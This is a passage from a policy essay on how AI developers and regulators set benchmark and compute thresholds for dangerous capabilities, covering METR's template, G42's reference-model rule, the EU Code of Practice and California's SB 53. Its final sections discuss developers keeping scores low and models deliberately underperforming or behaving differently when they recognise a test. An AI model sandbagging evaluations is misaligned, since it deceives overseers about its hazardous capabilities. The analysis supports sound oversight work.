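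The guard band on each test therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of tests to catch dangerous models. If each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a model that is over its limit, the whole list also has at most a 5% chance of passing such a model. A developer's only reason to widen the limits would be to reduce false alarms, and doing so would mean missing more dangerous models.

The independence assumption roughly holds for chance errors on different sets of questions, but a fault in the evaluation software can lower all the scores at once. When that happens, eight tests give hardly more protection than one.

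METR's guide scores also depend on how answers are sampled, and the method differs between the two biology tests. For one test, the scores of o1-preview and GPT-4o use "consensus@32", in which the model answers each question 32 times and the evaluator marks the most common answer. For the other, the scores of o1 and GPT-4o use pass@1, which marks a single attempt. A model that picks the right one of four options 40% of the time and each wrong option 20% of the time would score 40% with pass@1 but more than 80% with consensus@32. If a developer copied a limit from a consensus score but tested its own model with single attempts, the model could score far below the limit without being any less capable. The template allows methods like consensus@32 "where appropriate", so anyone filling it in should add the sampling rule to each limit.

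METR suggests that frontier developers publish two scores for each hazardous capability. The *early warning threshold* is a score below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the capability. The *hazardous capability indicator* is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. If these were 30% and 60%, for example, a score of 45% would be inconclusive and call for closer study. The gap between the two works like a guard band, but it covers uncertainty about what the test measures as well as sampling error.

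### Comparison with a model already cleared

A developer can also compare its model with another one instead of choosing a threshold score. METR reports that under the policy of G42, a technology company, G42 presumes its model is below a capability threshold if the model scores lower on the relevant open-source benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitively below that threshold. METR's template allows a similar argument based on general ability, and an outline of a safety framework by METR (2025) has a section headed "Similarly safe or safer models".

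Comparing a model with an outside reference model avoids having to decide how many points make a model dangerous. It also helps when leaked questions make a benchmark easier, because both models may benefit. Under G42's rule, the only margin of safety is how far the reference model is below the threshold, so a model exactly as capable as the reference passes about half the time. That does no harm if "definitively below" leaves enough room. But if developers could use models cleared by comparison as references for the next ones, capability could rise slightly at each step. G42 avoids this by requiring that someone has evaluated the reference model itself.

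The two scores must come from the same procedure, though. The original MMLU code and the 2023 harness ranked LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B in opposite orders, so if Falcon-40B had been the cleared reference, a G42-style presumption would have covered LLaMA-30B with one implementation but not the other. A developer that takes the reference score from another company's publication can't be sure that the procedures match, so it should run both models itself, on the same questions. Using the same questions also reduces the random error of the difference, because a hard question lowers both scores.

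### What European and Californian rules require

The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk based on training compute, but the Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI adds duties based on what models can do. Under Measure 4.1, as quoted by METR, developers who sign the Code define *risk tiers* for each systemic risk. The tiers must be "measurable" and refer to a model's capabilities, though they may also include its propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

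The quoted measures don't specify a benchmark or score, so each developer chooses its own. For cyberattacks, one company could set a tier at 50% on a hacking test with ten attempts per puzzle, and another could set it at 50% with one attempt. A model would reach the first company's tier at a lower level of capability. Developers must also keep at least one tier that their models haven't reached, so that there is always another warning level ahead, but a company whose model has just passed its highest tier can comply by defining a new one above it.

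California's Senate Bill 53 leaves even more to the developer. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. It doesn't prescribe how to measure whether a model could contribute to one. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

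The developer must publish its framework, "implement" it and "comply with" it, which gives legal weight to any threshold the company chooses. A company that writes "below 50% on MASK" and releases a model at 72% has plainly failed to follow its own framework. A breach is much harder to show if the company promised only an appropriate margin. The duty may therefore discourage companies from setting precise limits, although it was probably meant to make their promises more reliable. xAI's December 2025 framework, which cites the Californian law, still had both numbers. The June 2026 framework has none, but any link between the law and that change is a guess.

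A legislator could reduce this incentive by requiring developers to set their own score limit for each threshold and name the test, version and settings. Developers would also have to report the result, even when they decide that other evidence outweighs it. They could still use their judgment, and outsiders could see when they had decided against the test result.

### Compute or capability

Defenders of compute thresholds argue first that they can be applied earlier than benchmark thresholds. A developer can estimate compute before training, as Heim and Koessler note, but can't measure a score until there is a model to test. Magic's trigger applies at the end of a training run, when the weights could already be stolen, and METR notes that merely possessing a model with hazardous capabilities can be a risk. A company that needs months to improve its security needs earlier warning.

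They also argue that compute is easier to verify. To check xAI's dishonesty rate, an outsider would need the model, the exact prompt, the reasoning setting and the marking rules, and could still get a different rate if the rules changed. To check compute, the outsider needs records of how many processors ran for how long. These records can also be incomplete or false, but checking them doesn't require deciding whether a role-playing answer was a lie.

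Several policies address the argument about timing by having developers test models during training. Microsoft checks leading indicators of a model's abilities during pre-training, and Meta begins with an early checkpoint. Under METR's template, developers would fit scaling laws to forecast how much compute a model needs to exceed each limit. A forecast can give advance warning, which a final score can't, but forecasts are least reliable for abilities that appear suddenly, where warning matters most. In those cases, as on MMLU, scores stay flat until the ability appears, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

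Defenders of capability thresholds argue that compute thresholds miss gains from better methods and later training. In a small example of later training, Nous Research trained the finished model Qwen3-14B on programming problems for four days with 48 NVIDIA B200 processors, raising its LiveCodeBench score from 60.79% to 67.87%. Even if each B200 did the work of twenty A100s, this would add only about 1% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A threshold of 65% on that benchmark would detect the change, but a compute threshold almost certainly would not. The gain is in one skill on one kind of test, but it matters if that skill is the dangerous one.

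Better methods cause a slower drift by reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Ho and colleagues estimated that this compute fell 2.7-fold a year for language models up to 2023. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ after two years to catch the same ability. At the later estimate of sixfold a year, it would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²³. A regulator could lower the threshold on a schedule, but would have to choose a rate, and researchers estimate those rates by measuring loss or benchmark scores, so updating a compute threshold brings back the difficulties of capability measurement.

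Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a first filter can err toward catching too many models. If regulators set it low, it catches many harmless models, which capability tests then release. But a low filter makes more companies pay for testing, and a small specialised model could still pass beneath it. The Code of Practice combines the two approaches in a way that seems sensible. Measure 1.2 suggests triggers such as time, training compute, development stages and user access for lighter tests, and the Code reserves capabilities for the tiers. Developers therefore use exact quantities to decide when to test, while the less certain capability measurements determine what they must do about the findings.

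Companies have mixed performance and compute triggers less carefully. Naver, a South Korean internet company, plans to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if "performance" has increased sixfold. A percentage score above 17% can't rise sixfold without exceeding 100%, so the rule can't refer to an ordinary benchmark. Naver adds that the amount of computing can serve as an indicator, which makes the trigger usable but turns it into a compute threshold. Anthropic's trigger, a fourfold rise in effective compute, combines the two more carefully but has the conversion errors described earlier.

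### Reasons to score low

When a high score triggers restrictions, developers have a reason to avoid one. An evaluator can keep the score low through choices that are each defensible on their own, such as using a plain prompt, a basic scaffold or a small token budget, and stopping as soon as the result is low enough. Under Magic's policy, the company's own engineers run the benchmark, and a high enough score would halt their work.

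The market gives developers some reason not to score low on purpose. Companies advertise their benchmark results, and in the Grok 4.6 card xAI compares its model with its rivals' on more than a dozen tests of programming, engineering and office work. A developer that deliberately scored 49% on LiveCodeBench would look worse to the programmers it wants as customers. This is a good reason to include ordinary benchmarks in a trigger, as METR's template does, and to make developers publish the scores. Market pressure helps much less with tests of virology or hacking, where a low score loses a company few sales and may even reassure the public.

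For those tests, policies and codes specify how hard evaluators must try to bring out a model's abilities. An appendix to the Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art methods, including suitable tools, prompts and extra training. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, with the best scaffolds available, and regards any single result as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required tests without the training that makes models refuse. These rules are better than none, but "state-of-the-art" effort is hard to measure, and a regulator would need its own experts to judge whether a low score reflects the model's limits or too little effort by the evaluator.

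OpenAI describes its results as lower bounds, so a model's score may rise past a threshold as methods improve. A model at 48% may reach 52% within months without any change to its weights. A developer could handle this by setting the threshold lower from the start, or by repeating the test on a schedule, as METR's template requires.

An outside tester removes the developer's influence over the result, but the model's own behaviour can still lower the score. Under the Code of Practice, evaluators should also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming. xAI warned in its December 2025 framework that a model may behave differently, intentionally or not, if it recognises a test. An outside tester using the same recognisable questions would get the same misleading score.

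With limits on behaviour, such as xAI's, the developer still wants a low score, and it can get one by changing the model or the prompt. If customers of Grok 4 Fast get the honesty instruction, the lower rate is a real improvement, which the limit should encourage. If only the evaluator uses the instruction, the rate was measured on a version of the product that customers can't buy. A rule can prevent this by requiring the evaluator to test the model with the prompt that customers receive, and also without it if customers can remove it.
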